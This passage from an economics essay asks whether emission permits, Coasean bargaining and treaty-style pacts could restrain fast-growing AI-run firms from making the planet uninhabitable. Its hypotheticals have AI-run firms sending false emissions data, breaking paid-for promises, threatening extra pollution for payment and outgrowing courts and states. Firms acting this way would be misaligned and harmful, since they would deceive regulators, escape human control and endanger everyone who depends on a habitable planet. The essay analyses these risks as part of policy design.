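AI-run industry might do fairly well on the first of these. Mines, smelters and power stations are large and stay in one place, and a regulator could require permits for each site regardless of how many firms or AI systems operated there. But the market would have to include those sites. The sulphur programme prevented leakage within the power industry by covering almost all of it, whereas a cap on waste heat or greenhouse gases would have to cover nearly every country. Governments have been able to trade emission rights with one another under the Kyoto Protocol since 2008, but by 2015 they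 had made little use of this option.

Europe's second market avoids monitoring every car and boiler by making fuel distributors hold the permits. That would work for firms that buy their fuel or electricity, but a production web that generated its own power would have no outside supplier to regulate.

Continuous measurement should become cheaper as sensors and software improve, but it is unclear who would control the instruments. Surat's plants sometimes failed to send data, so the regulator assumed high emissions for the missing hours, and higher emissions for longer gaps. This gave plants a reason to keep their monitors running, but it would not stop an AI-run firm from sending false data. To detect that, the regulator would need its own instruments or independent people with access to the site.

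A penalty has to exceed the price of a permit, or firms will pay it instead. The sulphur market's $2,000 fine would have done little to deter firms in Los Angeles when permits there cost $60,000. RGGI avoids this problem by requiring three permits for each missing one, so the penalty rises with the price. With Surat's deposit, the regulator already holds the money and does not have to collect it from an unwilling firm. Of the features in these programmes, the deposit is probably the best suited to firms that people cannot easily coerce. It still works only if a firm values the deposit and needs permission to operate.

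The condition about technology is harder to judge. Power stations could switch to low-sulphur coal or fit scrubbers, and almost every plant in Surat already had some dust-removal equipment. No similar remedy exists for waste heat, because nearly all the energy a factory uses ends up as heat. Firms could use energy more efficiently or move production into space, but otherwise a strict cap would limit growth. AI systems might discover better methods quickly if permits were expensive enough, and there is evidence that the sulphur market encouraged innovation. If every firm then adopted the same methods, trading would save little, as it does among the identical firms of Case B. The cap would still limit emissions, but it would work much like a set of equal quotas.

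Fast growth would also make price spikes a greater danger than surplus permits. In an industry that doubled every year, Europe's surplus of 4% would last about three weeks, and even a 60% surplus like the one in Los Angeles would be gone in eight months. Banking permits for later years helps with price spikes, and does little harm when a pollutant builds up over decades, because total emissions stay the same. But it could be dangerous for waste heat. If the hundred firms saved 1,500 of their 4,000 permits in each of two years, they could emit 7,000 units in the third and pass a threshold at 6,000.

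The last condition, a legislature able to hold the cap, looks the weakest. As industry grows, a cap can hold emissions steady only if the permit price rises, and each increase gives firms more to gain from a looser cap. Governments have tightened caps when permits were cheap, as the RGGI states and Gujarat did. When permits became very expensive in Los Angeles, the authorities suspended the market for the plants that needed them most. The European Commission proposed lowering its cap more slowly when the price was near €79. Those governments answered to voters who breathed the air and could remove them from office. A legislature that depended on AI-run firms for revenue would face stronger pressure to issue more permits and have less reason to resist.

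## Coasean bargaining when people are far poorer than the firms

Taxes and permits need a government that can set a price or a limit and stick to it. Polluters and their victims can sometimes reach an agreement without one. If the people downwind lose more from a factory's smoke than the owner gains from it, they can pay the owner to stop, and both sides end up better off. Economists call this a Coasean bargain. But when the owner has the right to pollute, the victims need enough money to buy that right.

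### Coase's argument

The classic account of such deals is *The Problem of Social Cost*, by the British economist Ronald Coase (1960). He objected to treating pollution as something one party does to another. Protecting the victim harms the polluter, so he thought the task was to avoid the more serious harm. In his main example, a cattle-raiser's animals stray into a neighbour's field. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three destroy six. A ton sells for $1, so the third steer does $3 of damage.

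If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, the third steer costs him $3 in compensation. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer would pay the cattle-raiser up to $3 to keep only two, so the cattle-raiser gives up $3 by keeping the third. In both cases he keeps it only if it earns him more than $3. The law determines who pays whom but doesn't change the size of the herd. This result later became known as the Coase theorem.

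The theorem has four conditions. The right must have a clear legal owner, or nobody can buy it. Bargaining must take little time and money, and Coase includes in it finding the other party, negotiating, writing a contract and inspecting the results. The parties must be able to enforce the deal. Finally, wealth effects must be negligible, meaning that holding the right or paying for it must not change how much of the harmful activity people want or can afford to stop.

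Coase called the assumption of costless bargaining very unrealistic. He thought government regulation was particularly likely to help with smoke, because smoke usually affects many people. He also set questions of fairness aside.

The farmer can pay to save his crops with the money they bring in. Clean air gives people a similar income only if they can work for a living. If AI systems did nearly all the work, most people could not, so clean air would not bring them the money to pay for it.

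### The hundred firms and a poor public

In Case B, each of 100 firms gains 100q − q²/2 from emitting q units, and every unit does 60 of harm to people. If people hold the right to clean air and sell permission to pollute at 60 a unit, each firm buys permission for 40 units, the same amount it would emit under a tax of 60 a unit.

If the firms hold the right, each starts by emitting 100 units. Cutting to q units costs a firm (100 − q)²/2, so a cut to 40 costs 1,800 per firm, or 180,000 for all hundred. People would pay for this cut because it spares them 360,000 of harm. They would not pay for more, since cutting another unit would cost over 60 and spare them only 60 of harm. Each firm therefore emits 40 units whoever holds the right, in line with the theorem.

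Now suppose that people's whole income is 50,000, or 500 for each firm. The largest cut they can buy is given by

(100 − q)²/2 = 500

so 100 − q is about 31.6 and each firm still emits about 68 units. Even this is optimistic. It assumes that every firm accepts exactly what the cut costs it, and that people spend nothing on food. If they spent half their income, they could get emissions down only to about 78. At 68 units each, the firms emit over 6,800 in total, which is above the threshold of 6,000 in the earlier example. Staying below that threshold would cost 80,000.

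If the firms' gains grow tenfold, each gains 1,000q − 5q², and cutting to q units costs it 5(100 − q)². The same 500 then buys a cut of only 10 units, to 90. The size of the cut depends on people's income relative to the firms' gains. If income had also grown tenfold, people could again have paid for a cut to 68 units. At Binder's estimated rates of industrial growth, output would grow tenfold in roughly three to seven years.

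Giving people a right to payment does not restore the old result. If they must sell permission to pollute at 60 a unit, each firm now buys it until its marginal benefit, 10(100 − q), falls to 60, which happens at 94 units. People receive 564,000 a year, more than eleven times their original income, but they live with more pollution than if they had no rights and spent everything they had on cuts.

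### Why efficiency in money can endorse ruin

After the tenfold growth, 94 units is also the efficient level. Compared with 40 units, it gives each firm an extra 17,820 and causes an extra 3,240 of harm. A change is usually considered efficient if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. The firms could do that here, so the change is efficient even if they never pay.

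A catastrophe can also count as "efficient" under the same test. Holding total emissions to 6,000 instead of 9,400 would now cost the firms 578,000 more than the ordinary harm it would prevent. Crossing the threshold is therefore efficient unless the harm from the catastrophe is valued at more than 578,000. Before the growth, the efficient total was 4,000, which was below the threshold. Only the value of production to the firms has changed since then.

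The answer also depends on whether economists value the harm by what people would pay to prevent it or by the compensation they would need to accept it. Cutting emissions to 40 costs the firms 180,000. People with an income of 50,000 cannot pay that much, so the cut is inefficient by the first measure. If they would need 60 a unit to accept the harm, the cut is worth 360,000 to them, so it is efficient by the second measure.

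In 1991 the economist Michael Hanemann showed that ordinary economic theory allows a very large gap between the two measures, depending on income and on how well money can replace what was lost. For example, a person's well-being might equal income multiplied by air quality, with an income of 100 and air quality of 1.

| Air quality falls to | Most the person would pay to prevent it | Least the person would accept for it |
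|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 | 100 |
| 1/10 | 90 | 900 |
| 0 | 100 | No sum is enough |

The amount a person would pay to keep something cannot exceed their income, but the amount they would accept to give it up may have no limit. The two amounts may be close for a particular beach, because there are other beaches. Breathable air has no substitute, so the outcome of bargaining over it depends heavily on who initially holds the right to it.

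In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed make the more general point that each distribution of wealth has its own efficient outcome. In their example, one neighbour likes noise and the other likes silence. Giving the first a right to make noise makes him richer and his neighbour poorer, so the two may settle on a different amount of noise than if the neighbour had a right to silence. In an economy where AI-run firms owned nearly everything, the efficient outcome would mostly reflect what the firms wanted.

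### A right to refuse and a right to compensation

Calabresi and Melamed distinguish two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right has to buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, anyone can take or destroy it by paying a price that a court or agency sets. A homeowner can refuse to sell to a neighbour, for example, but not to a government that wants the land for a road and pays for it.

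Either side can hold the right, which gives four possible rules for pollution. The table applies them to the hundred firms, assuming people have 50,000 to spend if they must pay.

| Rule | Emissions per firm | After gains grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Firms may pollute only with people's consent | Whatever people accept, including 0 | Whatever people accept, including 0 |
| Firms may pollute if they pay 60 a unit | 40 | 94 |
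| Firms may pollute, and people can buy cuts | 68 at best | 90 at best |
| People may order cuts if they compensate the firms | 68 | 90 |

Calabresi and Melamed added the last rule to three that lawyers already discussed. Their example was a factory that employs poor workers and pollutes a rich district, whose residents would compensate the factory for using cleaner coal. The rule helps much less when the people harmed are poor and the firm is rich.

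Before the growth, a right to refuse and a right to compensation could both lead to 40 units. Afterwards, people with a right to refuse could still get 40 by asking 600 a unit, or they could sell permission for at most 6,000 units in total, but a right to compensation would not give them this choice. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) describes a liability rule as letting those who value a right more compel its transfer and pay damages, so if value is measured in money, the firms can compel the transfer of almost anything.

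Liability rules are useful when people cannot bargain beforehand. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of drivers, who cannot negotiate with everyone they might run over, so the law makes them pay damages after an accident. But damages have to reach someone who can use them, and the survivors of a ruined planet could not use the money to replace it.

A right to refuse pollution no longer protects people once they sell it. A hungry family might sell its share of clean air for a month's food, and its neighbours would have to breathe the pollution too. Calabresi and Melamed's answer to such sales is to make the right inalienable, meaning that its holder cannot sell it. They compare some rules of this kind to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast so that he could not give in to temptation later. They considered a complete ban on pollution unrealistic but thought inalienability could limit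 its level. In practice, that would mean a cap on emissions that no individual could sell away. Like every other rule in the table, it helps only if the firms respect it or someone enforces it.

### Hold-outs and free riders

So far this section has treated people as a single bargainer. Calabresi and Melamed show how bargaining can fail when many people are involved. In their example, a town's 100,000 residents would pay an average of $100 each for a park, or $10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total. The sale would produce a gain of $2 million, but it may still fail. Some owners may hold out for more than their plots are worth to them because they know the town needs every plot. Some residents may free ride by claiming they don't want a park and hoping others will pay for it.

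If firms have the right to pollute, the victims have to raise money together to pay them to cut back, and free riders can prevent this. If people have the right to forbid pollution, firms need everyone's consent, and a few hold-outs can block the deal. Free riding leaves each firm polluting at 100 units, while holding out leaves each at zero. Zero pollution might waste a great deal of useful production, but people could correct that later, which they could not do if the planet had become uninhabitable. This is a strong reason to give people the right to refuse.

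George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that free riding can arise even when meetings cost nothing. If people know only their own valuations and can refuse to take part, the chance of reaching a worthwhile deal can fall towards zero as the group grows. Each person's stated valuation hardly affects whether the deal goes ahead but does affect how much that person pays, so each has a reason to understate what clean air is worth to them.

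In 2000 Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson found that even without secrecy, people might not turn up to bargain. For example, three neighbours might each gain 10 from a drain that costs 15. Any two could profitably build it, and those who attend a meeting always agree to do so and split the cost. But a neighbour who expects the other two to attend does better by staying at home. If all three choose in the same way, the only stable pattern in which they sometimes build the drain is for each to attend half the time, and they then build it half the time. With thirty neighbours and a cost of 150, which is the same cost per head, the chance that they build it falls below one in a billion. There are also stable patterns in which just enough people attend, but everyone would prefer to be among those who stay at home.

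In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) propose a way to get the result of a bargain without bargaining. Under their "Coasean transfers", a regulator would compare each firm's emissions with the average and apply a price that depends on a public outcome, such as the change in temperature. In Case B, with a price of 60, firms would pay 60 for each unit they emitted above the average and receive 60 for each unit below it. They would all cut to about 40, their payments would cancel out, and people would pay nothing.

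This would solve the problem of poverty, though a regulator would still have to impose it. Andrei and Garlappi prove that everyone would vote for their scheme before learning their own circumstances, but in their model everyone shares in the value of a better outcome. The firms in Case B do not, and they would vote against the scheme because it would leave each of them with 3,200 instead of 5,000.

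### Paying for threats

When polluters hold the right to pollute, they can make money by threatening to pollute more. Coase noticed that a cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to get a bigger payment from a farmer. He regarded such tactics as preliminaries that would not affect the final agreement.

In Case B, a firm could threaten to emit 120 units instead of 100, which would reduce its profit by 200 and do 1,200 of extra harm. People would gain by paying it up to 1,200 to stay at 100. If all the firms made this threat, they could demand up to 120,000 in total, more than twice what people have. People might spend their whole income preventing extra pollution and have nothing left to reduce the pollution they already suffer.

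A single threat may be a bluff, since carrying it out costs the firm money. But a firm that expects to bargain every year might accept the loss once to show it is serious. Coase's preliminaries would then matter a great deal if they pushed emissions past a threshold, because no later agreement could undo the damage.

### People not yet born

Future generations cannot offer a payment or refuse one. Suppose that 20 of the 60 in harm falls on living people and 40 on people born later. If the firms hold the right, even rich living people who care only about their own losses would stop buying cuts once each firm was down to 80 units, because the next cut would cost more than 20. If living people hold the right and ask only for their own losses, they would sell permission for the same 80 units, so moving the right from the firms to them would not help future generations.

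Parents care about their children, so living people would probably take some of the later harm into account. A court could also appoint guardians for future generations. Guardians with a right to refuse could block a sale, but if they had to pay firms to reduce the harm, they would need money from living people. Calabresi and Melamed say that a reason to limit what the present generation may sell is the danger of leaving later generations a ruined environment they cannot repair.

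### Promises by the powerful

In 2003 the economist Daron Acemoglu asked why there is no "political Coase theorem". If bargaining leads to efficient results, citizens should be able to pay a ruler to give up a harmful policy. His main answer is that whoever holds power after the deal can break it. A court can hold a farmer to a contract, but no one can hold a ruler to one. If the ruler instead gave up power in return for a pension, the citizens could stop paying it.

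AI-run firms would be in the ruler's position if they grew strong enough to ignore courts. A firm that took 1,800 to stay at 40 units could keep the money and return to 100. People could reduce that risk by paying in daily instalments. But once the firm's gains had grown tenfold, staying at 40 units would cost it 18,000 a year, and it could demand ten times the old price even if the original contract hadn't expired.

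This matters most for deals that people might make while they still have leverage. A government could give firms control of land, power grids or weapons in return for a promise to protect the air. Once the firms had those assets, people would have only the promise. A safer bargain would leave people able to punish the firms for breaking it.

### AI agents as bargainers

Much of Coase's pessimism about smoke came from the cost of organising large numbers of people. Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could bring this cost close to zero. Each person would have an AI agent that knew their preferences and constantly negotiated for them. If a child on your street had asthma, your agent would quote a higher price to passing diesel trucks, and a truck's agent would pay it or choose another route.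 If a neighbour went into labour, everyone's agents would drop their prices to clear the road.

Krier also suggests ways to deal with hold-outs. Homeowners facing a developer could join a bargaining club, where each privately states a minimum price and software turns these into a single offer. Everyone would receive the same payment, so overstating the minimum would bring no extra money and could prevent the deal. People who repeatedly name extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a tax on the value they claimed.

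That tax makes sense for a garden wall but could be dangerous for air. After the tenfold growth, people who wanted no emissions would have to ask 1,000 a unit for 10,000 units, or 10 million in total. A 1% annual tax on that would be 100,000, twice their income. The clubs would also be voluntary, so Dixit and Olson's difficulty would remain when people had to raise money together. Agents could help with conditional pledges, such as an offer to pay 5 if everyone else does, but a single refusal would then cancel the deal.

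To address inequality, Krier proposes publicly funded agents for people who cannot afford them, vouchers like those Sweden uses for schools, or a basic allowance of computing power for everyone. He expects agents to become so cheap that a billionaire's would be no better than anyone else's, as with phones today. Ten thousand poor residents could also form a coalition almost instantly and name a collective price for a factory's pollution.

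These measures would make people better negotiators but give them little more to bargain with. The figures of 68 and 90 units already assume perfect bargaining at no cost, so better agents could not improve on them. The residents' coalition can demand a price only if its members have a right to clean air. Krier acknowledges that the starting rights determine who ends up richer, and that a poor farmer might sell pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He would start from existing law and leave changes to democratic politics. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would replace payments with equal votes. This would keep poverty from reducing people's influence, but only if the firms had to obey the result.

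He replies to Acemoglu that public records of negotiations would make broken promises and bribery riskier, and that automated audits would help catch officials who abused their power. This should work where an exposed official can lose an election or go to prison, but firms that people could neither dismiss nor punish would have little to fear from exposure.

One reader of the essay, commenting on the website of its publisher, the Cosmos Institute, worried that AI agents might differ in ability much more than people do, so those with better agents could cheat the payment system or bribe its regulators. Another reader expected bottlenecks as the number of bargains grew, and pointed out that a supplier might not find it worthwhile to negotiate with every customer.

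In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) examine AI agents that search, negotiate and buy for people or companies in ordinary digital markets. They expect transaction costs to fall dramatically. An agent can bargain with many sellers at once and wait for months, because its time costs almost nothing. But making it so easy to act also causes congestion, as when AI-written job applications overwhelm employers. And if an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes. That would favour the richer side in the most important negotiations, contrary to Krier's comparison with phones.

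Shahidi and colleagues leave open whether people would gain overall, and they set superintelligent AI aside. In workshop slides, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) assume that people will still have wants and use markets to satisfy some of them. That is reasonable for online shopping, but people could still have too little money for their wants to influence industry.

Rothschild's published discussion of the paper, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good*, concentrates on who would control the marketplace. Large platforms could stop outside agents from communicating freely, which would keep customers locked in and let the platforms take most of the gains. He prefers open markets in which people bring their own agents. He also warns that agents should be compared with fallible human negotiators, not with an ideal standard. On that comparison, agents might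 well improve many local bargains over noise or traffic. If AI-run firms owned the platforms, however, people would have to negotiate over air pollution on a system owned by the polluters.

Krier does not extend his proposal to catastrophe. He accepts that bargaining cannot deal with someone who wants to release a pathogen, and that the state must enforce contracts and prohibit acts whose risks nobody can price. His examples are mostly of single actors with a terrible weapon, but in Critch's story of the production web, the danger comes from many ordinary transactions, each of which agents could easily price. No single transaction is catastrophic, so the state would have to limit their total effect as well as ban catastrophic acts.

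## Habitability as a global public good

Coasean bargains are prone to free riding when many people have to pay for the same clean air. Economists treat this as a public goods problem, and a habitable planet is about as pure a public good as exists.

### The right amount and the voluntary amount

In 1954 the American economist Paul Samuelson gave mathematical form to an older European theory of how much of a public good people should supply. They should keep adding to it until the last unit costs as much as it is worth to all of them together. The lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods* use the example of Cecil and Dorothy, who share a flat. Suppose another square metre costs €20 a month and is worth €12 to him and €11 to her. They should rent it, because together they value it at €23, although neither would pay for it alone.

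In Case B of the hundred-firm example, where all the harm falls on people, the efficient level of 40 units per firm meets Samuelson's condition. The last unit cut costs a firm 60 and is worth 60 to people as a group.

Volunteers pay for much less clean-up than would be best for the group. Suppose each unit of clean-up costs 1, and the Gth unit is worth 10/G to every person. Someone living alone would buy 10 units, since the tenth is worth what it costs. A hundred people should buy 1,000 units, but once anyone has paid for 10, nobody gains by paying for an eleventh. Ten thousand people should buy 100,000 units but would still buy only 10. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that large groups fall further short of the best amount than small ones.

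In 1986 Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed that redistributing money among contributors to a public good leaves their total contribution unchanged, as long as the same people keep contributing. Anyone who receives €100 gives €100 more, and anyone who loses €100 gives €100 less. Taking money from AI-run firms that contribute nothing and giving it to people who do contribute would raise the total, but someone would have to make the firms pay.

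In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) found that in models where people give only to increase the supply of a public good, the share who contribute shrinks towards zero as the economy grows. He took this as evidence against the models because they don't match even basic facts about charity. Real donors may also enjoy giving, or want others to see them give. An AI-run firm that pursued output would have neither motive unless its designers had supplied one, so the models might describe such firms better than they describe people.

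### Harms that one firm can cause

Contributions to a public good do not always add up, as Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides. He imagined a low island where each citizen builds the dike on their own land, and the sea comes in over the weakest stretch. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. For example, if several countries try to deflect an asteroid, only one needs to succeed for all of them to be safe.

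| Type of good | Planetary examples | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Limiting waste heat, greenhouse gases or the loss of oxygen | Many firms do too little, or one very large firm does |
| Weakest link | Containing a dangerous organism or a self-copying machine | One firm is careless |
| Best shot | Deflecting an asteroid, or inventing a cheap way to clean the air | Nobody makes a large enough effort |

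Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected the least free riding with weakest-link goods and the most with best-shot goods, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. Dikes around an island are a weakest-link good because the lowest one determines whether everyone floods, so an islander who skimps on his dike floods his own house. An islander who lived on a boat would not have this reason to build, and his neighbours could drown however high their own dikes were. An AI-run firm that needed no food or air would likewise lack this reason to help keep the planet habitable.

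Careful firms could still cause a disaster if there were enough of them. If each firm has a 99% chance of getting through a year without a fatal accident, a hundred firms have a 37% chance that all of them will, and a thousand have almost no chance.

Fast growth would also give a single firm more power to spoil a good that depends on the sum of efforts. Suppose 99 of the hundred firms stop growing and one keeps doubling. After seven doublings, that firm would be larger than all the others combined. This would take about 245 years at the historical growth rate of energy use, but only seven to fourteen years if output doubled every one or two years, as Binder estimates it could.

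### Pacts without an enforcer

A government can force its citizens to pay for public goods, but no authority can do the same to countries. Sometimes a country can take control of the resource instead. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* gives the example of Iceland, which extended its fishing limits in steps from three miles to two hundred between 1930 and 1975 and could then keep foreign boats out. No country can close off a share of the atmosphere, so countries have to rely on treaties that they are free to leave. AI-run firms that had outgrown the state would also have to rely on agreements that they were free to leave.

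Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked what self-enforcing environmental treaties can achieve. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving, no outsider gains by joining, and the members want to keep its terms. Suppose a party gives up 10 by showing restraint, and its restraint is worth 3 to every party, itself included. No party would show restraint alone, because it would lose 7. In a pact of k members, each member gets 3k − 10.

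The stable pact has four members. With three, each would lose 1, so they would stop restraining themselves. With four, each gains 2, and a member who left would lose that gain because the other three would stop restraining themselves. With five, each gains 5, but a member who leaves gets 12 from the other four's restraint without restraining itself.

The calculation doesn't depend on the number of parties outside the pact. A pact of four achieves 40% of the gain from full cooperation if there are 10 parties in total, and 4% if there are 100.

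A large pact can form when each party has little to gain. If one party's restraint gave each of 100 parties only 0.11, a pact would need 91 members to be worthwhile, but even with all 100 inside, each would gain only 1. Barrett (1999) found more generally that a self-enforcing treaty can hold about 200 countries together only when the gains from cooperation are small.

In Case A, where the firms together bear a third of the harm, a pact of all hundred would reduce emissions to 80 units each. But the cost of restraint there rises with each further unit cut, and in Barrett's model a stable pact can then include only three firms. Each member cuts 0.6 units and each outsider 0.2, so total emissions fall from 9,980 units without a pact to 9,978.8 with one. In Case B, the firms gain nothing from restraint, so no pact forms.

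Firms that dealt with one another every day could threaten to punish a cheat the next time. In game theory, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any agreement this way. Barrett objects that parties can renegotiate. If 99 firms abandoned restraint because one had cheated, they would hurt themselves too, so they would rather forgive the cheat and carry on. The cheat can foresee this and so has little reason to believe the threat. The more a firm can gain by cheating, the harsher the punishment must be to deter it, and harsher punishments are even less believable.

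Other researchers are more hopeful about the size of pacts. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) shows that a stable pact can be arbitrarily large under different assumptions about costs. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that pacts can be large and grow over time if members cooperate only partially.

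The laboratory evidence is mixed. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that few players joined a pact that required members to do what was best for them jointly. Groups did much better when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all. *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty* found that pacts grew when the public good was worth more, contrary to the theory. But in all this work the members benefit from the public good, so it does not show how a pact could form in Case B.

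### A known threshold

Cooperation becomes much easier if everyone knows where a catastrophe begins and would suffer from it. Suppose the hundred firms do not mind ordinary pollution, but a catastrophe that costs each of them X begins once total emissions pass 6,000 units. If the other 99 firms emit 60 units each, the last firm can gain 800 by emitting 100, but doing so would set off the catastrophe. It will hold back if X is more than 800. If the others all emit 100, the last firm cannot prevent the catastrophe, so it emits 100 too.

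Both outcomes are stable, and all the firms prefer the first. They only need to agree on it, as drivers agree on a side of the road, and then no firm gains by breaking the agreement. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) describes a treaty of this kind, which the threat of catastrophe in effect enforces.

Even then, firms may fail to avert a catastrophe they want to prevent. In Case A, a joint pact would already bring them down to 80 units, and going from there to 60 would cost each firm only another 200. Together they would agree to that to avoid losing 500 each. But if the others stayed at 60, a single firm could gain about 792 by returning to 99.8 units, which is more than the 500 it would lose in the catastrophe.

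X includes only the firm's own loss. If a catastrophe would kill everyone on Earth but cost the firms nothing, each firm would still emit 100 units.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on how people behave near a known threshold. Students in groups of six each received €40. In each of ten rounds, they could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to one another. If the group paid in at least €120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, each student had a 90% chance of losing it.

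When groups that missed the target had a 90% risk of losing their remaining money, only five of ten reached it, although a student who paid €2 every round in a successful group kept €20, and one who paid nothing in a failing group could expect only €4. Groups generally failed when the risk was 50% or 10%. At 10%, students in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep €36 each, so they had little reason to contribute, and firms that a catastrophe would barely affect would have even less.

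Barrett blames the failures at 90% mainly on the ban on talking and argues that a treaty would have solved the problem. If one of six parties to such a treaty withdrew, the other five would pay €84, just enough that the outsider would gain by adding the last €36. The outsider would then be left with €4, compared with €20 if it had stayed in, so it would do better not to withdraw.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) assigned 400 students to groups of ten. Each student could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. The €1 chips represented removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. The students could communicate before buying by proposing a target for the group and pledging an amount themselves, but neither was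 binding.

| What the students did not know | Average number of chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The loss, between €10 and €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold, between 100 and 200 chips | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| The loss and the threshold | 80 | 0 of 10 |

In each of the two groups that failed with full information, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was unknown, most students broke their pledges. They promised about 16 chips each on average and bought about 8.

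The incentives explain most of the difference. If the threshold was 150 and the other nine students had bought 135 chips, a student could buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid losing €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each expensive chip in that range reduced the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. Together with the usual €0.05, this made the chip worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group, but it cost €1.

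A little uncertainty about where a climate tipping point lies harms cooperation less than a lot of uncertainty. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that groups would cooperate if the range of uncertainty was narrower than a certain width, and would not if it was wider. Their experiments strongly supported this prediction.

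Uncertainty about the threshold also makes restraint harder for the hundred firms. If they knew the threshold was 5,000 units, each would stay at 50 as long as the catastrophe would cost it at least 1,250. If the threshold could be anywhere between 5,000 and 7,000, an extra unit would add only a 1 in 2,000 chance of catastrophe, and a firm would stay at 50 only if the catastrophe would cost it at least 100,000. A government can set a cap at the cautious end of the range, but a voluntary pact may collapse. AI systems might locate thresholds more precisely than scientists can today, which would help firms coordinate if they stood to lose something from the catastrophe.

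### Montreal, Kyoto and climate clubs

A treaty can also create its own penalty for staying out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bans its members from trading those chemicals with non-members. In the earlier example of 100 parties, restraint costs a party 10 and gives each party, including itself, 3. If each member's trade ban costs an outsider 0.2, joining has a net cost of 7 but avoids a loss of 0.2 for every member, so every outsider gains by joining once the treaty has more than 35 members.

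Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them, which makes threats to impose them hard to believe. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible mainly because production would otherwise have moved to non-members and undone the members' efforts. Rich countries also compensated poorer ones for the cost of complying, which made the threat fairer. When Russia threatened to break the rules, the other members got it to back down by hinting at trade restrictions. Every member state of the United Nations has since joined.

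The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases but had no comparable way to keep countries in. Barrett warned at the time that its negotiators had given too little thought to enforcement, and that the treaty might never take effect or might not last. It took effect in 2005, but the United States never ratified it and Canada later withdrew. Penalties for breaking the limits could achieve little because a country could escape them by leaving.

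Barrett also doubted that the Montreal approach would suit the climate. Making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, and he thought it virtually impossible to work out the emissions behind every traded product. The European Union now attempts this for a few imports, such as steel and cement. In 2015 William Nordhaus proposed a simpler penalty. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. In his simulations, pacts without a penalty were stable only if they cut emissions very little, while small tariffs could support a large club that made substantial cuts.

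Unlike a natural threshold, tariffs can influence a party that gains nothing from restraint. In Case B, the trade loss would have to exceed the full cost of 10, so a club would need more than 50 members before an outsider wanted to join. But if no member gained from restraint, each would be paying 10 to avoid a penalty that the members themselves imposed, and they would do better to abolish the club, so it needs a core of members who want a habitable planet.

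That core also has to be large. If people controlled 60 of the 100 parties, an outsider would lose 12 in trade by staying out, so it would join. If they controlled 30, it would lose only 6, so it would stay out. A production web that traded almost entirely within itself would lose even less. People would therefore have to form such a club while they still controlled much of the economy, and its members might lose ground later if restraint made them grow more slowly than outsiders.

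### Repair and shielding

People who cannot stop the damage might try to adapt to it. *Adversity is a school of wisdom* (2014) draws on work by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, who in 1972 distinguished self-protection, which makes a loss less likely, from self-insurance, which makes it smaller. Removing carbon dioxide from the air protects everyone by making a catastrophe less likely. A sealed shelter reduces the loss for those inside but does not change the likelihood of the catastrophe.

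Repair does not require the firms' consent or depend on a promise they might break. In Case B, the firms emit 10,000 units a year, so people would have to remove 4,000 to stay below a threshold of 6,000. With their whole income of 50,000, they could afford this if removal cost at most 12.5 a unit. With the same income, they could afford at most about 3.6 a unit if emissions doubled, and about 0.5 if emissions grew tenfold.

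Repair of this kind cannot remove waste heat, but people could reflect sunlight to compensate. Cancelling the heat from ten doublings of energy use would require reflecting 17% of the sunlight Earth now absorbs. Crops would get less light, and firms that relied on ground-based solar panels would have a reason to oppose the plan.

Repair is also a public good, so people would again be tempted to let others pay for it. A country that could afford the whole job and valued its own survival enough might do it alone. But repair takes energy, land and materials, and AI-run firms could outbid people for all three.

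A shelter avoids free riding because its owners can keep out anyone who hasn't paid. This exclusion also makes it a poor substitute for a habitable planet, since most people might be unable to afford a shelter, and those who could would have less reason to pay to repair the planet. Closed habitats are difficult to run even with outside help. In the early 1990s, eight people lived for two years in Biosphere 2, a sealed complex in Arizona. Oxygen fell from about 21% of the air to under 15%, and the operators had to pump more in.

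## Ostrom's conditions for governing a commons

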